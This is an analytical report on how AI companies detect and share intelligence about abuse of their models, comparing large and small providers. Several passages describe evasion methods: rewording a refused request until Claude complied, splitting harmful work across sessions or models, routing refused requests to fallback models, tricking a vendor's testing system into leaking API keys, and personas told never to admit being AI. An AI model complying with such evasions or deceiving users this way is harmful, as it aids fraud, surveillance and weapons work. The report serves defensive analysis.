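The number of techniques attackers used was a poor guide to their skill. The least skilled averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk actors, but received the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic explains that the campaign was dangerous because the attackers let Claude carry out most of the attack as an autonomous agent, a method the catalogue has no entry for.

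The share of actors who were medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic does not give the size of each group. If the groups were equal in size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 percentage points, so the 23-point rise is probably not due to sampling.

The rise could still be partly a result of how Anthropic chose the accounts. The sample includes only the 832 banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques. If its detection improved most for complex attacks, or if long autonomous sessions left more to analyse, riskier accounts would become more likely to enter the sample. To explain the whole rise, they would need to have become about 2.6 times as likely to enter it, relative to other accounts. That would be a large change, but the published summary does not rule it out.

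Because the sample leaves out some bans, it also understates how much of this abuse Anthropic found.

None of these figures has a denominator, the number of accounts the company examined. The closest is from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five biology cases Anthropic published in the same report would, on their own, give a much more alarming picture of how such institutions use Claude.

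### How cases come to notice

The reports often leave out how a case began. The table below covers three reports from 2026. A case counts as the reporting company's own discovery only if that company credits its internal detection or investigations. Each distilling company counts as a separate case.

| Report and type of case | Cases | Own detection or investigation | Outside tip | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
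| OpenAI, February: scams, influence and targeting of US officials | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| OpenAI, August: the Burke Institute | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September: influence operations | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September: conventional weapons | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic, September: biology | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic, September: surveillance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Anthropic, September: cyber operations | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
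| Anthropic, September: distillation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Anthropic, September: dating apps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 51 | 13 | 3 | 35 |

Three of the 16 cases with a stated origin began with a tip. Meta tipped off OpenAI about a Russian operation that placed articles in African media. INPACT alerted Anthropic to the Bangui account, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was producing batches of 50 political tweets. News coverage of Dark Clark does not explain how OpenAI noticed it.

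The real share of cases that started with tips could be well above three in 16, because an internal investigation can start with a newspaper article or a competitor's report. For example, Anthropic found the account behind the 70 fake news sites during "ongoing investigations" into influence operations in the region, but does not say what prompted those investigations. Because 35 origins are missing, the table can't show whether large providers depend mainly on their traffic or on information from others. It does show that even companies with enormous traffic sometimes need others to tell them about an operation on their own service.

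### Estimating what the companies miss

The two companies' reports do not estimate how much abuse goes undetected. They could make a rough estimate from outside tips, using a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals:

total operations ≈ (found by the company × found by outsiders) / found by both

Suppose a company finds 20 operations in a year and outsiders independently find ten on the same service. If the company's 20 include four of the outsiders' ten, it is catching an estimated 40% of operations, which implies a total of about 50. The 40% would probably be too high, because careless operators are easier for everyone to find. Companies would need to publish how many outside tips concerned accounts they had already flagged for anyone to make this estimate, and these reports do not include that number.

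Individual cases give some idea of what developers miss. The FBI and at least one law firm publicly warned about a scam in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover fraud victims' money. OpenAI later described banning the ChatGPT accounts behind the scam but did not date the bans, so it is unclear whether the warnings came before them.

Detection can also come late. A group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for guided weapons, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic blocked many requests but missed others. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

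In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local AI models. Banning the consultant's account ended Anthropic's contribution but did not affect the system already in use.

### Banned operators who return

Counts of bans also overstate the lasting effect, because some operators come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described banning a new set of the operation's accounts, which were generating content aimed at Africa and Britain. The operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

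The Kenyan operator had also returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban, which is why OpenAI contacted Anthropic. If each company counts its own bans, one persistent operator can appear in the statistics several times.

Companies save what they learn from an investigation so that they can detect an operator who returns. Anthropic expected the operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news network to open new accounts, so it built detection based on the operation's behaviour. It does not report how often such detection catches returning operators, which would be one of the more useful measures of whether an investigation was worth the effort.

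### Indicators and self-interest

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's report on the November 2025 espionage campaign for giving no indicators of compromise, such as IP addresses or malware samples. Without these, other companies could not check whether the same attackers had been in their networks, and independent analysts had little evidence to test Anthropic's account against.

In September 2026 Anthropic published many more details. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, it listed network addresses, Telegram group identifiers and the places where they had stored stolen data. For the fake news sites, it gave sample domains and the identifier of their shared hosting set-up. It withheld some information, including the names of the biology researchers' institutions and details that it sent directly to Apple and Google about how the dating apps had evaded app-store review.

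Indicators like these can confirm that an attack took place, but not that AI did most of the work, because only the provider has the prompts. For instance, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that attacked hotel guests by tampering with Wi-Fi systems. Microsoft's earlier report on that method, published in July 2026, supports Anthropic's account of the intrusions but is not evidence for its statement that the group used AI at every point in its operations.

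Some indicators also go out of date quickly. The same Russian group kept rebuilding its malware to avoid detection, so a published description of one version might be useless within days. Several of Anthropic's indicator lists for surveillance cases contain document templates and categories of targets instead. Other AI companies could look for these in prompts, but they would be of little use to an ordinary company defending its network.

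Both companies have commercial reasons to choose some cases over others. In June 2026 OpenAI described two Chinese influence campaigns. One criticised American data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends. The other appeared to be connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI acknowledged that the data-centre campaign did not seem to have changed public opinion. That campaign may well have been worth reporting, but a neutral investigator choosing cases by the harm they caused might have picked others.

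The companies publish some findings that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese security services, but complied when the user reworded the request. Claude then produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", including close monitoring of their movements. In a related case, Claude helped across many sessions and Anthropic's safeguards never intervened. Anthropic would probably have left these cases out if it chose cases only to advertise its safeguards.

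## What small developers miss, and what they can still see

OpenAI and Anthropic miss some abuse despite their traffic and investigators, so a small developer's handicap is only the abuse it misses that they would catch. That handicap is large when an operation does only a small part of its work on the small developer's service. But a small developer may have nearly all the evidence a large one would if most of the operation's work happens there.

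### The dating-app network

Anthropic tracks the dating-app studio as GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it has caught abusing AI. The studio aimed its apps at users in the United States. Users swiped through a feed where about three in four profiles were AI personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matches and messages used up a quota that users could refill with in-app coins, so the studio earned more from longer conversations.

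Claude played the personas, whose conversations came to about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or as many as 94 per person they talked to. The studio instructed Claude never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Some users told personas about serious illness or acute distress, and the personas carried on. The studio's own software generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

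The studio recruited real people to do what the personas couldn't, and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. A live call from one of them could reassure a user who doubted the app. When a user matched with a worker, another company's small model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio also used a non-Anthropic model to moderate photos and voice recordings and to score how attractive people's faces were. An image-editing model produced the personas' pictures.

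Much of this would be acceptable in an honest business. Companion apps use AI characters that stay in persona, and a dating app might well suggest replies to its members. The fraud depended on advertising that promised everyone on the service was human, and the models could perform their tasks without being shown that advertising.

The company behind the reply suggestions therefore had little chance of noticing the fraud on its own. Real workers chose the replies and real users received them, so the traffic it saw looked like an ordinary dating app's. The image company had a slightly better chance. If it knew that its customer ran a dating service, it could have asked why the service needed to make up thousands of members. Otherwise, it could not have ruled out that the customer was a games studio or an advertising agency.

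Anthropic could see the most revealing part, the instruction never to admit to being automated, but honest role-play apps use similar instructions. The studio reached Claude mostly through Chinese proxy networks and many throwaway organisations. Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often disrupts such accounts, so it may have detected the studio through its accounts before its conversations. Anthropic then passed details to the companies whose models the studio used for side jobs, which may be how they first learned of the fraud.

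### "Stop News"

The Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" also divided its work among several companies. OpenAI thinks a marketing company probably ran it, partly because the same accounts wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites. The operators would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a video script, then a French translation of the script, then a description and hashtags to help people find the video.

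In the most elaborate cases, the users split a Russian script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video-model prompt for each one. The finished videos matched those prompts. Other videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI could not determine which companies' tools made the scenes or the newsreader.

One video praised the Africa Corps, a Russian force. The company that generated its scenes would have received short visual descriptions, which could have come from anyone making a documentary. The company that made the newsreader may have received whole scripts saying that France was bad for Africa and Russia was good for it, but many people sincerely hold that opinion. The best evidence that it was insincere here was the Russian original, which the operators had given to OpenAI. OpenAI also knew the operation from the year before.

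Other developers probably also saw only part of the fake-news operation in Bangladesh. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic believes the operator probably used 1,500 image prompts with other companies' models. Those companies would have received descriptions of the pictures, but not the invented stories or the operator's remark that "no one knows the news is fake".

Missing part of the "Stop News" operation would have done the public little harm. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel with the newsreader did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had cited or shared them. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale from three to two after the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that its apparent partnerships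 with British websites were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to those sites.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several models. Researchers have also found that people can split a harmful task among models that are each safe on their own. A small developer's model can therefore pass thorough testing and still be used for one stage of a harmful operation.

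### Thirty AI companies in four days

Small AI companies can also be victims of a coordinated operation. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking criminal who had broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The attacker then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, which included working API keys for several AI providers. The attacker began using the vendor's keys to run further attacks.

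The attacker used the same infrastructure to try similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. Each company could have noticed the attempt against itself, perhaps as a strange instruction in an input or an unfamiliar network address. But it could not tell from its own records that about 29 others had been targeted in a similar way that week, which distinguished the campaign from the routine suspicious traffic that every internet company gets.

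The campaign also moved so fast that a warning might have come too late. If the first company had needed a week to investigate before telling anyone, the campaign would already have been over.

### Does abuse move to weaker services?

When enforcement tightens in one place and crime moves elsewhere, criminologists call this displacement. If large AI providers displace abuse onto small developers, the small developers will have more abuse to detect, despite having less traffic and threat intelligence to help them detect it.

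The clearest published example concerns Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation. Before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write hacking exercises, and wanted solutions from a strong American model. They tried Claude Fable first, but Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results until Zhipu gave up. The researchers then collected solutions from another American lab's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

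Anthropic has an interest in this story because it makes Fable's safeguards look good, but it also admits that one of the less protected models people turned to was its own. Neither of those models belonged to a small developer, so the case shows people moving to a less protected model but not whether the developer's size matters.

Displacement can also happen within one company's range of models. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. That gap will shrink as weaker models improve.

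The biologists' platform automated the process. It had a fallback for requests that Claude would refuse, and the developer checked it with a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The platform's operator kept using Claude for other work even after the ban.

These cases suggest that operators keep using the most capable model and send only the requests it refuses to another provider. That provider then receives traffic made up largely of requests refused elsewhere, which should make abuse easier to detect. If displacement raised the prevalence of abusive accounts on a small service from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, 47% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier worked example would be correct, up from 0.9%. However, the provider would benefit only if it had a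 detector and someone to read the alarms. A platform that sent all its users' refused requests through one account would also appear as a single abusive account, however many people were using it.

Criminal tools can send abuse to a different AI developer without their users' knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot, sold to romance scammers, that used AI models to write dating messages. Another group, which spoke Russian and Ukrainian, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, which Anthropic does not name, while its software stole their Anthropic login details. The seller of such a tool can change the model behind it at any time, perhaps to save money or avoid refusals, and the new provider would receive all the tool's customers at once.

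None of these cases shows abuse moving to a small company. Anthropic does not name the biologists' fallback models, OpenAI could not identify the video tools, and the small model in the dating apps may well have come from a large firm. The evidence would probably look like this even if abuse often moved to small companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see people leave or divide their work, but usually not where they go, and the companies they go to publish much less.

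### What smaller companies disclose

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The total covers breaches of its terms in general, including its rules on supported countries, so coordinated abuse may be a small part of it. Smaller companies' voluntary disclosures tend to describe methods rather than give totals.

ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices to millions of people, is a mid-sized example. Its *Safety* page lists classifiers, human reviewers, internal investigations and outside organisations that provide insights about misuse, much the same resources that Anthropic describes. The page does not give the number of reviewers, investigators or banned accounts. An older version mentioned "a growing team of moderators".

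Mistral AI, a French lab, has automated moderation that flags users' data. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that grades AI companies on openness, quotes Mistral's terms in its *Mistral Transparency Report*. The terms let Mistral use flagged data to enforce its rules and train its models. Mistral AI's *Report Content* gives the public a complaint form and mentions anonymised statistics on the reports received. Anyone who reports a private chat must share it first. A user who received a bad answer can do that, but a scam victim has only the message they received and can't share the scammer's chat that produced it.

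European law may make more figures public. Online services must publish data on their content moderation at least once a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* says that the company publishes such reports. Even a complete count of closed accounts would not show how many belonged to the same operator.

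A company that says nothing publicly about abuse may have no investigators and so nothing to report, or it may have good investigators who prefer not to tell abusers what they can detect. Its silence therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or whether it can detect abuse.

Regulators can get answers that companies do not volunteer. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four providers of AI companions to describe how they had protected children in the previous three months. The questions were about child safety rather than coordinated abuse, but the answers show how much monitoring the companies did. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, two providers, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to moderation or trust and safety. Neither checked both inputs and outputs across all its models for unlawful and harmful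 material, and a third provider, Chai, did not check all its outputs.

These companies had gaps in their checks on individual messages, a more basic safeguard than linking accounts, so a shortage of traffic was not their first problem. Some have since made changes. For example, Chai upgraded its user reporting system, and Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

The companies also had to disclose how many reports they had received worldwide that turned out to describe real breaches of their rules.

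| Company | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 1,527 | 642 | 3,164 |
| Chai | 8 | 28 | 504 |
| Chub AI | 47 | Not in its rules | Not in its rules |
| Nomi | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Character.AI confirmed about 190 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation as Chai. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, only about five times as many had used Character.AI as Chai. The survey is a poor measure of worldwide use, but it makes it unlikely that a difference in abuse explains the whole gap. Character.AI's users may have found it easier to report abuse, or its staff may have confirmed a larger share of the reports they received. All 47 of Chub AI's reports for the period came from trusted flaggers, outside bodies with expertise in such material.

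Companies' reports of abuse also vary in quality. US companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies that each filed at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. The list includes Character.AI's parent company and the image-generation firm Invoke AI, but also Amazon's AI services and Elon Musk's xAI, so being large did not guarantee useful reports. More than a million of Amazon's reports concerned images found in training data, for which there may have been no user to identify. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

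### Defences that need little traffic

A small developer can know its customers personally. A company with 40 business customers could open an account on each customer's product and use it for an afternoon. In the dating-app case, anyone who compared the advertisement promising real people with the instructions to the model would have seen the fraud. An arranged demonstration would be less reliable, because the studio had designed its apps to behave differently while Apple or Google was reviewing them.

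This works only if the provider refuses customers it hasn't met. The dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers and throwaway organisations, and a small provider with open sign-up wouldn't have known whom to visit any more than Anthropic did. Turning away anonymous customers also costs a young company revenue it needs to grow.

Small developers can still easily notice a large customer. The dating apps generated about 169,000 messages a day. On a service handling a million messages a day, that would have been about a sixth of the traffic, and the developer would presumably have wanted to know who such a valuable customer was.

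Limits on new accounts can make an operator easier to notice. If each new account could send only 100 messages a day, the dating apps would have needed almost 1,700 accounts. On the small service imagined earlier, with 200 sign-ups a day, that is more than a week of new customers. Such a limit does nothing against abuse that needs few messages, such as the grant application that the virologist finished in about an hour using a reseller's account.

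A narrow product makes some abuse look out of place. A company that sells help with tax returns should notice if a customer starts asking for 50 tweets about a Kenyan minister. But abuse that resembles the product's normal use is harder to spot. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, probably on behalf of Russian government and defence customers. Each request seemed mundane. The manager revealed the purpose by also using Claude to write briefings that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A company that sold AI tools for purchasing departments might have seen the quotes and tenders but not the briefings, and would then have had little reason to suspect the manager.

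Identity checks can prevent some abuse without detecting it. ElevenLabs makes users of its most realistic voice-cloning tool pass a voice check, so they can clone only their own voice. It also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me, voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. Neither measure depends on how many customers the company has. But they would not have stopped "Stop News", because an invented newsreader does not need a real person's voice.

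In early 2023, when ElevenLabs' product was still in beta, the news site Motherboard found people on the forum 4chan sharing cloned voices of celebrities such as Emma Watson. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that the company responded by stopping free users from creating custom voices, among other measures. Requiring payment is a fairly weak filter, and Biometric Update doesn't consider a $5 price much of a barrier. But releasing a risky feature to a few customers first would give even a tiny company time to review how they use it.

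The same approach could work for biology, where Anthropic favours vetting the users of its strongest models. A small lab would have fewer applicants to vet and might be able to call each applicant's institution. It would still need someone who can tell whether a proposed experiment is alarming, and many small labs will not employ a virologist. Those labs can disable the capability for everyone, though this would hinder some honest research.

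### Open-weight models

These defences work only if the developer runs the service. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* does not apply to the company's open-source models, or to products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. A developer of any size that only publishes open weights has no traffic to monitor.

A large provider sometimes sees part of an operation that also uses a privately run model. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software that chose which radars and missile sites to jam, and at one point changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher connected the software to a second model that ran on an internal network. Anthropic knows about that model only because the researcher also used Claude.

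### How much a small provider misses

Some abuse is hard for every provider to detect, so the table rates what a small provider misses separately from how much of that is due to its size. The evidence supports only rough ratings. They are for a provider that runs its own service, checks messages with a classifier and has someone who can review the messages it flags. Based on what eSafety found in 2025, Nomi and Chub AI would have done worse on every row.

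Crime from a single account gets the best rating partly because the model itself refuses some malicious requests. An app built on a large company's model benefits from these refusals too. An Iranian operator who used Claude to build malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Anthropic says Claude refused nine of them. Claude's safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller, innocent-looking pieces.

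The rating for distillation depends on where the campaign takes place. Zhipu's pipeline for cleaning up Claude's reasoning averaged about 77,000 exchanges a day, which a small service would probably notice. But the distillers in Anthropic's cases wanted the strongest American models, so most small developers are unlikely targets.

| Type of abuse | How much a small provider misses | How far its size is to blame | Main reason |
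|---|---|---|---|
| Crime from one account | Some | Slightly | The evidence is in one account's text, and reading it takes staff rather than traffic |
| Influence operation spread over many services | Nearly all | Mostly | With 0.1% of the market, it has a 0.4% chance of holding five of an operation's 1,000 accounts |
| Fraud | Much, unless it knows the customer | Partly | The lie is often outside the conversation, though a big customer stands out on a small service |
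| Distillation | Little of the surge, but usually who is behind it | Partly | Heavy traffic is obvious, while naming the company takes investigators and outside information |
| Dual-use biology | Much | Partly | Even large providers cannot read intent from the text, and a small one may have no biologist to ask |

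## How AI developers share intelligence

A small provider can rarely recognise a large operation from one or two accounts, but one may be enough if another company has told it what to look for. In the earlier example, an operator spread 1,000 accounts over many services, and a provider with 0.1% of the market had a 0.4% chance of holding the five accounts it needed to recognise the operation. Suppose a larger provider sent it a list of payment details that covered all the operator's accounts. A single match would expose the operation, so the small provider's chance of finding it would rise to 63%. If the list covered only three in ten of the accounts, the chance would be 26%.

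### Tips between companies

The simplest channel is a message from one company's investigators to another's. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had worked together to shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's security business already tracked the groups, and OpenAI had records of what the groups had asked its models. Microsoft also promised to notify other AI companies if it found hostile actors using their services. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold access to its models, so the two companies had closer ties than typical rivals.

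Closer competitors now do the same. OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator who produced political tweets, and Meta told OpenAI about the Russian operation that placed articles in African media. Unlike a bare network address, a tip like this can describe what the suspect is doing, and it can arrive the same day. The receiving company can check its own records and decide for itself whether to ban anyone.

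However, the sender has to know whom to tell. OpenAI could not identify the companies whose tools had made the "Stop News" videos, so it could not warn them. A small developer may also have no public address for warnings, or no one whose job is to read them.

### Published indicators

Public reports reach every developer, and anyone may use the indicators in them, but the reports are slow. The attacker who targeted about thirty AI companies needed only four days, while Anthropic published the dating-app studio's domains and relay address in September 2026, about five months after the two weeks of traffic it described. OpenAI reported on the Chinese police user about four months after the user asked for help with the campaign against Takaichi.

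A delay of months in publishing threat intelligence matters more when a provider deletes text after 30 days. If a domain is published in September, the provider can watch for it in new traffic but can no longer search April's prompts for it. Providers often keep account and payment records longer, so it is still worth searching those for an email domain or network address used at sign-up. The document templates that Anthropic published for some surveillance cases appear only in text, so they are of little use for finding old abuse.

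Operators can read the reports too. Once a provider publishes a domain, the operator has a good reason to stop using it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Six large companies also have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions earlier trials in which the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports.

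The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them. Members can share the names of suspected actors, their methods and their indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

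The definition of threats covers only threats to the models, not every harmful use of them. Using a stolen API key clearly fits, and a distillation campaign that uses fraudulent accounts probably does too. An influence operation that opens ordinary accounts and asks the model to write tweets does not obviously fit any of the three categories, yet it is the kind of abuse that small providers are most likely to miss because of their size.

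The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive. They can use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, plan their response to incidents, find weaknesses in their own systems, improve their safeguards, develop safer models, test models, do safety research and write safety policies. Google could test Gemini against a jailbreak that OpenAI had shared, but could not use the jailbreak to advertise that ChatGPT was easier to break. The list doesn't mention closing accounts, though there would be little point in improving misuse detection if a company could not act on the results.

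The Forum describes this sharing as ongoing but publishes no deadline for passing on a discovery, so a member could take weeks to warn the others and still comply with the published terms.

The first-year results are encouraging but vague. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or bad purposes. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Neither update gave the number of items shared or accounts banned. Most of the Forum's examples would help a company test and strengthen a model, but none describes how members caught an organised abuser.

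### The April 2026 exchange on distillation

Distillation is the clearest case of members sharing information about particular adversaries. On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to help them detect distillation. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, called this an announcement by the companies, which overstates how much they had said publicly.

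The three companies have good reason to compare records, because the same proxy networks can serve several distillers and one distiller can use several American models. When Zhipu collected answers from another American lab's model and had Claude grade them, neither lab's records contained the whole process. If the labs had compared the timing and content of the requests, they might have recognised that the requests were part of the same project.

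There is little public evidence so far on whether the exchange works. Alibaba's distillation campaign took place mainly after the sharing began, and it still collected more than 100 million answers. The sharing may have helped Anthropic find the campaign sooner or kept it from growing larger.

The companies were also unsure how much information they could legally share with one another, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. They indicated that clearer rules would let them cooperate more.

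### Government channels

The White House science office promised in an April 23 memo to give companies more information about large-scale distillation attempts so that they could coordinate against them, Defense One (2026) reported. It also promised to promote wider sharing among American developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require assessments of such attacks, publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

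One result of the government's growing interest was a September advisory in which three US agencies named six Chinese companies. A small developer can read it as easily as OpenAI can, but the list does not help much with searching account records because distillers do not sign up under their own names.

Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that grew out of a June 2026 executive order, handles software flaws rather than abusive accounts. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily report vulnerabilities that AI models have found. The clearinghouse checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes them to those who can fix the software, using a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, companies still report active attacks through other channels.

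Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* adds that the arrangement includes developers of open-source models, though officials did not identify them. A small developer could benefit by learning of a flaw in the software that runs its service, but it would not learn that a customer was running a romance scam.

President Trump announced a separate AI task force in October 2026. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that it did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps manage Gold Eagle and has long worked with private companies. On November 12, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks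 without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes these as possible approaches rather than adopted rules.

In July 2025 the Trump administration also proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, where companies could exchange warnings with one another and with the government. This would be closer to what a small developer needs. By February 2026, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency had said there was no timeline for creating it, according to FDD.

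People who want more sharing disagree about whether it needs a new institution. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, argued to a House subcommittee in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than starting from scratch, because they already rest on trusted relationships (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is a good argument for the six companies that have those relationships, but it is less persuasive for a developer that has none, which would still need someone to let it into an existing channel.

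### What a small developer receives

The Forum has said it wants to include more companies. In February 2026 it planned to pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. Meserole's testimony in June described an agreement among the six members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to July 31, 2026, lists no later update on sharing.

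Even if the pilot succeeds, the term "frontier AI companies" would probably exclude most small developers. A lab that trains its own advanced models might qualify, but the owner of an app built on someone else's model almost certainly would not. The Forum has reasons to expand slowly. A collection of working jailbreaks is dangerous if it leaks, and each new recipient increases that risk. Small developers also have less to share in return.

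Sharing more information would not always help. Meserole advised channels to focus on meaningful and actionable signals, and the Forum warns that too much low-value material can burden recipients. OpenAI can assign an investigator to a doubtful lead, but a company with ten employees may have to take someone off product work to pursue it.

Intelligence sharing can also affect competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Gomez was discussing safety policy in general. But if only the largest companies received warnings about abusers, their services would become safer than those of smaller rivals, an advantage the smaller rivals could not easily match.

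The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 organisations proposed in August 2026, may become a wider channel for sharing intelligence. Members would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and study the causes together. They might also publish detection rules and tests for others to reuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, SAFE focuses mainly on AI agents that fail or misbehave. It could suit cases like that of the vendor whose automated testing system gave its credentials to an attacker, but it does not seem designed for sharing details of abusive customers.

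| Channel | Who sends to whom | Speed | What the receiver may do | What a small developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tip | One company to another | Potentially the same day | Check its records and act, subject to any conditions the sender sets | A warning, if the sender knows its service is involved |
| Public report | A large provider to everyone | Often months | Anything lawful | The same indicators as everyone else |
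| Forum agreement | Six members to one another | No published deadline | Nine safety and security uses | Nothing directly |
| Distillation exchange | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through the Forum | Not public | Presumably the same nine uses | Nothing directly |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure operators, through the government | Depends on how quickly officials check each report | Fix software | Warnings about flaws in software it uses |
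| SAFE, if it goes ahead | Participating organisations to one another | "Timely", with no fixed limit | Improve its own defences | Lessons from failures of AI agents |

Of the channels that already exist, only direct tips and public reports can tell a small developer about an abusive customer.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Some of the caution about sharing comes from the law. The main American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. It protects companies from lawsuits over that sharing, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and limits how regulators can use what companies submit. Sharing is voluntary, but a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat.

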